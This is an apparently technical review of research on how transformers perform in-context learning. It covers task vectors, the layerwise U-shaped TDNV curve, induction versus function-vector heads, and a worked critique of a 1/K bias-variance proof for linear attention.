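The researchers attribute the shift towards the second mode to the amount of data per task. When they kept the data per minor task constant, the shift disappeared over the range they could test. Making the model wider only delayed it. These results agree with Gibson and colleagues' explanation of their lower threshold, since a model learns each chain more slowly if it sees that chain less often, but they fit Gibson and colleagues' capacity limit less well.

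In 12 pretrained models, the researchers compared ordinary word tasks with versions that applied an unnatural change to the input or answer. The hidden states for the altered tasks were nearly at right angles to those for the ordinary ones, except in Gemma 3 4B. The researchers did not intervene on these models, so it is unknown whether the two sets of directions also have separate effects in them.

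### Context during training

A model can learn a rule during training or learn to find it in the prompt each time. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, argue that useful context in the training data encourages the second. They define the least information about a task $\tau$ that the weights $W$ must hold for the error to stay within a limit $\rho$, given a context of length $c$:

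$$\mathcal{I}_c(\rho) = \inf\, I(W;\tau) \quad \text{subject to error} \le \rho$$

They prove that this minimum cannot rise as the context grows, because a model can always ignore the extra text. The proof does not show that training reaches the minimum, so the argument depends on experiments.

The models had 20 million to 750 million weights and were trained on the same ten billion tokens from books, with context windows from 512 to 32,768 tokens. Performance on language-understanding tasks and on questions without supporting text peaked at a window of about 2,048 tokens and declined at longer windows. A control with equally long sequences but no useful distant context showed neither the gain nor the decline.

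Next, they fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on questions about health, economics, law and psychology. Each question came with eight documents, of which none, four or eight were from the relevant field. Training with more relevant documents improved accuracy when the test documents supported the right answer, but lowered it when they were misleading or absent.

Training only the feed-forward networks made three smaller Qwen3 models better at answering without documents. Training only the attention heads made them better at using helpful documents but easier to mislead. This suggests that the balance between feed-forward and attention learning affects where a model stores task information, although accuracy with and without documents is only indirect evidence of what the weights store.

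The effect of adding demonstrations during training also depends on the task. In small models trained on synthetic problems, more demonstrations made the models rely more on the prompt for bit and string operations, but not for arithmetic modulo 10. For a letter-shifting cipher, only the longest context made a difference.

These results suggest that the strength of a compression phase could depend on a model's training data as well as its size. Summarizing the demonstrations is more useful to a model that has learned to take rules from its context. Uzunoglu and colleagues did not measure TDNV, but they found that fine-tuning with relevant documents increased attention to the context mainly in the middle layers, whereas the two-phase account places most of the extraction in earlier layers.

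### From small models to pretrained ones

Researchers can control a small model's training data and trace a complete circuit in it, but the circuit that matters most can change with model size. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a task representation, in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. In the smallest model, removing either kind had a similar effect on accuracy. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads, as long as the strongest function-vector heads were kept.

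This seems to contradict the near-total loss of accuracy when Yang and colleagues removed induction heads from Llama2-70B, but the two studies chose heads differently. Yang and colleagues chose the heads that attended most to the demonstrated labels, which may include many function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt chose heads that continued repeated sequences of random tokens, and excluded any that were also function-vector heads.

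Yin and Steinhardt also followed the heads during training. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads, but none changed in the opposite direction. They suggest that induction is an easier first step towards the more effective function-vector mechanism. Gibson and colleagues' models made a similar shift, from two-point generalization to memorization, but for a different reason. The task vector came to dominate because the models could memorize a limited set of chains, and the shift made them perform worse on new chains.

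Other small models pass through different stages. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) describes three training phases, each with its own circuit, in a two-layer transformer with attention layers followed by a classifier. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) reports that task vectors emerged during fine-tuning, and that their separability depended on how distinct the relevant patterns were in the pretraining data. These differences make it risky to infer a large model's training history from any one small model.

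Small models are more useful for testing what in-context learning requires. The induction-head circuit shows that a transformer can infer a new rule without first summarizing it in a task vector, but not whether large language models ever do this on real tasks. Researchers could study that question directly by tracking TDNV, task-vector accuracy, induction heads and function-vector heads across Pythia's public checkpoints. If the U-shaped TDNV curve appeared while induction heads were still dominant, it would not depend on the function-vector heads that replace them.

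## What theory explains and what it leaves out

Models acquire the U-shaped TDNV curve during training, but the training experiments don't explain why it has that shape. The theory in Jiang and colleagues' paper addresses the narrower question of why, at the most compressed layer, hidden states for the same task become more alike as the number of demonstrations grows.

### Bias and variance in a task vector

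Jiang and colleagues start from an ideal task vector, $\mu_t(\infty)$, the average hidden state that prompts for task $t$ would give if they contained infinitely many demonstrations. They split the state for prompt $i$ with $K$ demonstrations into this vector and two deviations:

$$h_{i,t}(K) = \mu_t(\infty) + b_t(K) + e_{i,t}(K)$$

Let $\mu_t(K)$ be the average state over prompts with $K$ demonstrations. The bias, $b_t(K)$, is this average minus the ideal vector, and the variance term, $e_{i,t}(K)$, is one prompt's state minus the average. For example, in one dimension, suppose the ideal vector is 10, the average state over prompts with four demonstrations is 8, and the state for one of those prompts is 9. The bias is then −2, and the variance term for that prompt is +1.

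In the letter tasks, the length of the bias fell roughly in proportion to 1/K, and so did the squared length of the deviations. Adding demonstrations therefore reduced both errors, whereas in classical statistics reducing one often increases the other. The distance between task means levels off when K is large, so TDNV should also fall roughly in proportion to 1/K.

Because the second rate describes a squared length, the typical deviation shrinks more slowly than the bias. Going from four to 16 demonstrations cuts the bias to about a quarter but the typical deviation only to half. The choice of demonstrations therefore accounts for a larger share of the distance from the ideal vector as prompts get longer.

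No prompt can hold infinitely many demonstrations, so measuring the bias requires a stand-in for the ideal vector, such as the average at the largest K tested. The bias is then zero at that K by construction, so the measured curve is less informative near that K than at small K.

### Averaging in one layer of attention

To explain the two rates, Jiang and colleagues analyse a single layer of linear attention, a simplified form of attention that is common in proofs. They treat each demonstration as one vector. The output at the query is

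$$h'_q(K) = \frac{1}{K+1}\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{K} z_i v_i + z_q v_q\Bigr)$$

Here $v_i$ is the vector for demonstration $i$ after multiplication by a learned matrix, and the score $z_i$ measures how well that demonstration matches the query. The last term, $z_q v_q$, is the query's own contribution. Averaging over prompts gives

$$\mathbb{E}[h'_q(K)] = \frac{1}{K+1}\,\mathbb{E}[h'_q(0)] + \frac{K}{K+1}\,\mathbb{E}[h'_q(\infty)]$$

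With K demonstrations, the zero-shot mean has a weight of 1/(K+1), so half of the initial bias remains with one demonstration, 20 per cent with four, and 6.25 per cent with 15, the default in the letter experiments. The variance falls because an average of many independent quantities varies less than any one of them.

### Gaps in the proof

The proof in the first version of the paper has several gaps. The corrections below are not in that version, but most of its conclusions still hold with them.

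Jiang and colleagues treat all K + 1 terms as independent draws from one distribution. But every score $z_i$ depends on the query, so a query that produces high scores enlarges all the demonstration terms. The terms are independent only when the query is fixed. The query's own term can't share the demonstrations' distribution either, because the zero-shot mean would then equal the ideal vector, leaving no bias to reduce.

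With a fixed query, the argument works and gives a neater result than the printed theorem. Let $s$ be the variance of one demonstration's term, equal for two tasks, and let $D$ be the distance between their ideal vectors. Then

$$\text{variance} = \frac{K s}{(K+1)^2}, \qquad \text{squared distance} = \frac{K^2 D^2}{(K+1)^2}, \qquad \text{pair ratio} = \frac{s}{K D^2}$$

The pair ratio is exactly proportional to 1/K, even for small K. If it is 1.5 with one demonstration, it is 0.1 with 15. The same model explains why adding copies of existing demonstrations left TDNV almost unchanged. Copying every demonstration increases the deviations and the distance between the means by the same factor, so the ratio depends only on the number of different demonstrations.

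If the query varies, part of the variance does not shrink as the number of demonstrations, K, grows. Each query has its own ideal vector because it scores the demonstrations differently, and adding demonstrations does not bring these vectors closer together. Suppose the demonstrations contribute 16/K to the variance and the differences between queries contribute 1. The total is then 2 with 16 demonstrations and 1.1 with 160. If the total shrank as 1/K, it would be 0.2 with 160. The formula for the mean still holds, since it does not require independence.

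The measured decay of roughly 1/K therefore fits a fixed query best. Jiang and colleagues mention averaging over queries, which suggests that the queries varied. If they did, their contribution must have been small over the range of K tested.

*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) reports an experiment on eight semantic relations, using prompts with one, two, four and ten demonstrations. The researchers located the hidden states in a low-dimensional space of concepts, then subtracted each query's zero-shot position to remove part of the query's influence. The remaining spread shrank more between one and four demonstrations than between four and ten. A 1/K law would give a similar pattern, with 75 per cent of the initial variance disappearing between one and four demonstrations and another 15 per cent between four and ten. But the amount of contraction differed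 between relations, and the researchers did not report a fitted rate alongside the plots.

In the one-layer model, the distance between tasks should level off as demonstrations are added, but plots in *Assessing the Limits of In-Context Learning beyond Functions using Partially Ordered Relation* (2025) suggest that it shrinks. In Pythia-2.8B, the task vectors for three tasks (divisibility, the order of whole numbers and the order of binary strings) formed separate clusters with up to 30 demonstrations but increasingly merged as the number rose to 100. However, each plot used one set of demonstrations with ten different queries, so it shows the spread across queries, which the 1/K law leaves out. The plots were also made with t-SNE, which preserves neighbourhoods better than distances.

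The theorem's notation also doesn't match its proof. The theorem states that the variance of the output's squared length falls as 1/K, but the proof calculates the trace of the covariance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. For example, a number that is +1 or −1 with equal probability always has a squared length of 1, so the variance of its squared length is zero, but its average squared distance from the mean is 1. Jiang and colleagues measured the average squared distance, and they state the law in that form on their project page. If the theorem is restated with this quantity, its conclusion holds for a fixed query.

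Jiang and colleagues also say the weights in their simplified attention add up to 1, as in ordinary attention, but dividing by K + 1 does not ensure this. If two demonstrations and the query have scores of 2, 3 and 1, dividing by three gives weights that add up to 2. Ordinary attention would divide by the sum of the scores, so the remaining bias would depend on how strongly the query attends to itself. If the query's own score is five times that of each demonstration, the zero-shot part keeps a weight of 5/(5 + K), which is 25 per cent with 15 demonstrations instead of 6.25 per cent. The bias still falls in proportion to 1/K when K is large, but the exact percentages do not apply to ordinary attention.

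Jiang and colleagues describe new, unique demonstrations as independent draws, but if no pair can repeat, each draw affects the next. For a task with 26 possible pairs, the average of 15 different pairs has 44 per cent of the variance that independent draws would give. The limited alphabet could therefore make the variance fall faster than 1/K.

### More demonstrations and more layers

Even a flawless version of the theorem would not explain why TDNV falls and then rises across layers. The theorem describes how TDNV changes with K within one layer, not how it changes across layers at a fixed K. If TDNV in layer $\ell$ is $c_\ell / K$, the 1/K law holds whether the constants $c_\ell$ fall and then rise, fall all the way to the last layer, or stay the same.

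The proof also cannot simply be applied to each layer in turn. It assumes that the demonstration vectors are independent, which is plausible before the first layer. But by the middle of a language model, where Jiang and colleagues measured the 1/K decay, each demonstration's hidden states already contain information from earlier demonstrations.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that future work study the two phases with infinitely many demonstrations. If the query is fixed and the 1/K law holds in every layer, the within-task variance would vanish throughout the network in that limit. TDNV would then be zero in any layer where the task means differ, and the U shape would disappear. A theory of this limit would therefore need a varying query or a different measure, such as task-vector accuracy. The information bottleneck, which Jiang and colleagues cite in support of the compression phase, does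 not explain the expression phase.

*Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that the number of demonstrations and the depth of the model should be considered separately. It compares a knowledge task, in which one demonstration raised accuracy from 0 to 70 per cent, with a categorization task that needed more than seven demonstrations to exceed 80 per cent. In both tasks, early-exit accuracy jumped in the middle layers consistently across different numbers of demonstrations. The model apparently does not need extra layers to combine extra examples. This fits the idea that attention averages many demonstrations in parallel, but it does not explain why the jump comes in the middle layers.

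### Choosing what to extract next

Raj and Reddy (2026), in *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, ask when a model with many layers can infer a task better than a model with one. They give both models the same communication budget, meaning the total amount of information that the examples can pass on. A one-layer model has to choose everything it extracts at once. A deeper model can extract a little, then use the result to decide what to extract next:

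$$\Phi_{\ell+1} = \Phi_\ell \oplus \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_{\ell+1}(x_i, y_i, \Phi_\ell)$$

Here $\Phi_\ell$ is the function vector after layer $\ell$, $N$ is the number of examples, and $\lambda_{\ell+1}$ determines what the next layer extracts from each example. The symbol $\oplus$ means that the model appends the new average to the old vector. After the last of these layers, a feed-forward network combines the function vector with the query to make a prediction.

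Depth helps only if the results of early measurements change which measurements are worth making later. For linear functions whose weights have a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the uncertainty left after a measurement doesn't depend on the value measured, so the best sequence of measurements is known in advance and a one-layer model does as well as a deeper one.

Raj and Reddy contrast this with tasks arranged as the leaves of a tree. A tree with eight levels has 256 tasks and 255 branching points, but only eight of those points lie on the path to any one task. A deep model can measure the first branch and use each result to select the next branch to measure. A one-layer model has to fix all its measurements in advance. It can combine all the branches at one level into a single measurement, but this dilutes the signal. In one example, noise hides the path after about 2.8 levels with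 this method and after about 5.6 with the deep model's branch-by-branch method.

Trained models behaved largely as predicted. Depth made almost no difference for Gaussian tasks. Deeper models did better on the tree but fell short of the adaptive strategy. To test whether early results guided later layers, Raj and Reddy took the settings that determined what each layer extracted for one task and inserted them while the model performed another. This greatly increased the error if the two tasks' paths separated early and the insertion began in an early layer. Late insertions and those between neighbouring tasks had little effect.

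The theory suggests why tasks become distinct gradually over the layers. If a model makes one measurement per layer, two tasks that share their first three branches have the same expected function vector until the fourth layer. Similarly, a language model might separate "next letter" from "two letters on" later than it separates "next letter" from "uppercase". Plotting TDNV across layers for each pair of tasks could test this.

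Raj and Reddy's theory does not predict the second half of the U-shaped curve. In their model, the function vector grows through all the layers that extract information, and a single block at the end does the decoding. They note that researchers consistently find function vectors in the middle of large models, but their theory does not require half of the layers to come after the vector is complete. Their design also builds in the separation between gathering information and applying it to the query, since the examples cannot use the query.

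### Layer-by-layer classification

Lutz, Haris and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics*, extracted an explicit update rule from small transformers trained to classify points from labelled examples. Trained weights are usually hard to read because a model can carry out the same method in many equivalent coordinate systems. Lutz and colleagues randomly reordered the features and the labels inside every layer, which forced the model to use a method that did not depend on their order. The predictions stayed nearly the same as those of ordinary models, and the weights became regular enough to give

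$$A_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(\alpha X_\ell X_\ell^\top + \gamma Y_\ell Y_\ell^\top\bigr), \qquad X_{\ell+1} = X_\ell + \alpha' A_\ell X_\ell, \qquad Y_{\ell+1} = Y_\ell + \gamma' A_\ell Y_\ell$$

The rows of $X_\ell$ and $Y_\ell$ hold the features and labels of the examples. Each row of $A_\ell$ gives more weight to examples with similar features and labels, and the softmax makes the weights sum to 1. Each layer adds a weighted average of the examples to every example and updates the query in a similar way. The numbers $\alpha$, $\gamma$, $\alpha'$ and $\gamma'$ set the strength of each effect and can change from layer to layer.

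Lutz and colleagues prove that the gap between classes grows with every layer when the labels dominate the weights. This is closer to the steady separation found in image classifiers than to a fall and a rise. Every layer both summarizes the examples and works on the query, so the model never switches from one to the other. But the result does not rule out two phases in a language model. It concerns classes within one prompt, while TDNV compares tasks across prompts, and the models have no feed-forward networks.

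Another theory of depth concerns prediction error rather than the arrangement of hidden states. In *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2026) study linear regression in a deep model with linear attention. If the inputs have the same statistical structure in every prompt, extra layers help only when the number of examples is limited. If the structure varies between prompts, extra layers help even with unlimited examples, because the model cannot learn a single correction during training that works for every prompt's inputs.

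*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* comes closest to predicting separate stages. It tentatively suggests that, by the middle layers, the model has finished collecting the statistics it needs from the context, and its hidden states lie close to the directions that represent tasks. In the last layers, some of the geometric properties the researchers expected of task vectors no longer held in two experiments. The suggestion would explain why task structure peaks in the middle layers, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the peak. It does not predict where the peak should occur or how large a late rise in TDNV should be.

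### A task vector as one demonstration

Another line of theory concerns what a compact state can represent. Dong et al., three of whom also worked on the two-phase paper, propose that a task vector acts like a single demonstration that the model forms by combining the original ones. They first called this the Linear Combination Conjecture, but the ICLR 2026 version uses the term "representative demonstrations" instead.

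The idea that a task vector acts like a single demonstration comes from an analysis of transformers with linear attention, trained on prompts with an input, an arrow and an output in each demonstration. In one solution that training can reach, the first layer joins each input to its output and also writes weighted sums of the demonstrations at the arrows. With weights $\beta_i$, a task vector contains the combined input $\sum_i \beta_i x_i$ and the combined output $\sum_i \beta_i y_i$. When it is inserted into a zero-shot prompt, the next layer processes it like one demonstration.

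The vectors did not improve the linear models' predictions under normal conditions. Dong et al. show that the vectors become useful when training randomly deletes tokens, because they provide a backup copy of the demonstrations. If each arrow token can attend only to earlier demonstrations, the best weights are larger for recent demonstrations. In a language model, changing a recent demonstration also altered the task vector more than changing an early one. Unequal weights could help explain why errors in later demonstrations do more harm in the letter tasks.

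Saliency maps gave further support. In layer 10 of a language model, each output token drew mainly on its own demonstration. In layer 12, just before the best layer for inserting a task vector, the final arrow drew on all the output tokens. Unlike the formula in the two-phase paper, the saliency formula used for these maps takes absolute values before summing across heads, so opposite effects do not cancel.

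### Why one vector may not be enough

In the linear model, the prediction for a query $x$ is proportional to $Wx$, where $W$ is a sum of one matrix $y_i x_i^\top$ per demonstration. Suppose the letter a has the vector (1, 0) and A has the vector (0, 1), and the task is to switch the case. The two demonstrations a → A and A → a give

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

which correctly exchanges the letters. An equal combination of the demonstrations has the input (½, ½) and the output (½, ½), so it gives

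$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 1/4 & 1/4 \\ 1/4 & 1/4 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix turns both letters into (¼, ¼), so the model can no longer use the letter to choose an answer. Any single demonstration has the same limitation because its matrix has rank one, so every output lies along the same line.

Dong et al. tested this by mixing a task with its reverse in one prompt, for example a → A and B → b. The table gives Llama-7B's percentage accuracy, first with ten demonstrations and then with a task vector.

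| Task | Forward | Reverse | Both directions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase to uppercase | 100 / 91 | 100 / 99 | 100 / 55 |
| English to French | 83 / 84 | 82 / 70 | 54 / 35 |
| Present tense to "-ing" form | 99 / 95 | 100 / 97 | 80 / 41 |
| Present to past tense | 98 / 91 | 99 / 96 | 52 / 33 |
| Singular to plural | 88 / 78 | 94 / 89 | 76 / 51 |
| Copy | – | – | 100 / 98 |
| Antonym | – | – | 83 / 73 |

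Switching case gives the clearest result, because accuracy stayed perfect with the full prompt but fell to little better than chance with the task vector. Inserting the vector often produced the right letter in the wrong case. For past tenses and French, the full prompt also did much worse when the directions were mixed, so only part of the task vector's drop in accuracy reflects the limits of a single vector.

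Dong et al. expected copying and antonyms to be exceptions. They prove that a rank-one matrix can turn $x$ into $y$ and $y$ back into $x$ only if the two vectors are equal or exact opposites. They treat antonyms as exact opposites, but the experiment does not measure whether the model's vectors for "happy" and "sad" are opposite.

Taken literally, the rank-one argument implies that a task vector cannot capitalize or even copy several different letters, but task vectors did both tasks well. If the vectors for a, b and c point in independent directions, a rank-one matrix cannot handle all three, because it maps them onto the same line. Llama must therefore supply part of the answer itself, perhaps by carrying the query letter forward and using the task vector only to choose upper or lower case.

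Once the query can pass through, a rank-one change could solve the mixed task. If one direction in the hidden state encodes case, the model only has to reverse the state along that direction. A simpler explanation for the failure is that the inserted vector carries one fixed instruction, such as "uppercase", while the mixed task requires an instruction that depends on the query. The accuracy figures are consistent with both this and the rank-one explanation.

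The rank-one limit applies when a single vector combines the demonstrations and a later layer reads it linearly. It does not apply in Gibson and colleagues' simplified model of Markov chains, where one task vector could convey a whole chain because a nonlinear network decoded it.

In practice, a task vector is also only roughly equivalent to one demonstration. In Llama-13B, a task vector without demonstrations gave 85 per cent accuracy on linguistic tasks, against 56 per cent for one ordinary demonstration. On knowledge tasks the two were almost equal, at 69 and 70 per cent. On some tasks, a task vector must therefore be a better example than a typical demonstration. Describing it as a "representative demonstration" is consistent with this result but does not explain it.

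If a single vector contains too little information, several should help. Dong et al. inserted different task vectors at every arrow in prompts with one to four demonstrations. On the mixed tasks, this raised accuracy by only 1.3 to 2.1 percentage points over inserting one vector at the final arrow. On translation, it made no difference or slightly lowered accuracy in three of the four comparisons. The demonstrations in those prompts may already have supplied much of what the extra vectors would have added.

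Some failures may also come from the way researchers obtain the vector. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (Yang et al., 2026) trained task vectors directly instead of copying hidden states. The trained vectors were more accurate than extracted ones and worked at arbitrary layers and positions. Their effects also passed through the later layers in a largely linear way, which makes linear models a more realistic starting point than they might seem. But training can find a vector that the model would never form from demonstrations, so these results show only what the later layers can use. Training one vector to switch case in both directions would test whether a single vector has the capacity for that task. If it succeeded where the extracted vector failed, the bottleneck would lie in how the model combines its demonstrations or how researchers extract the result.
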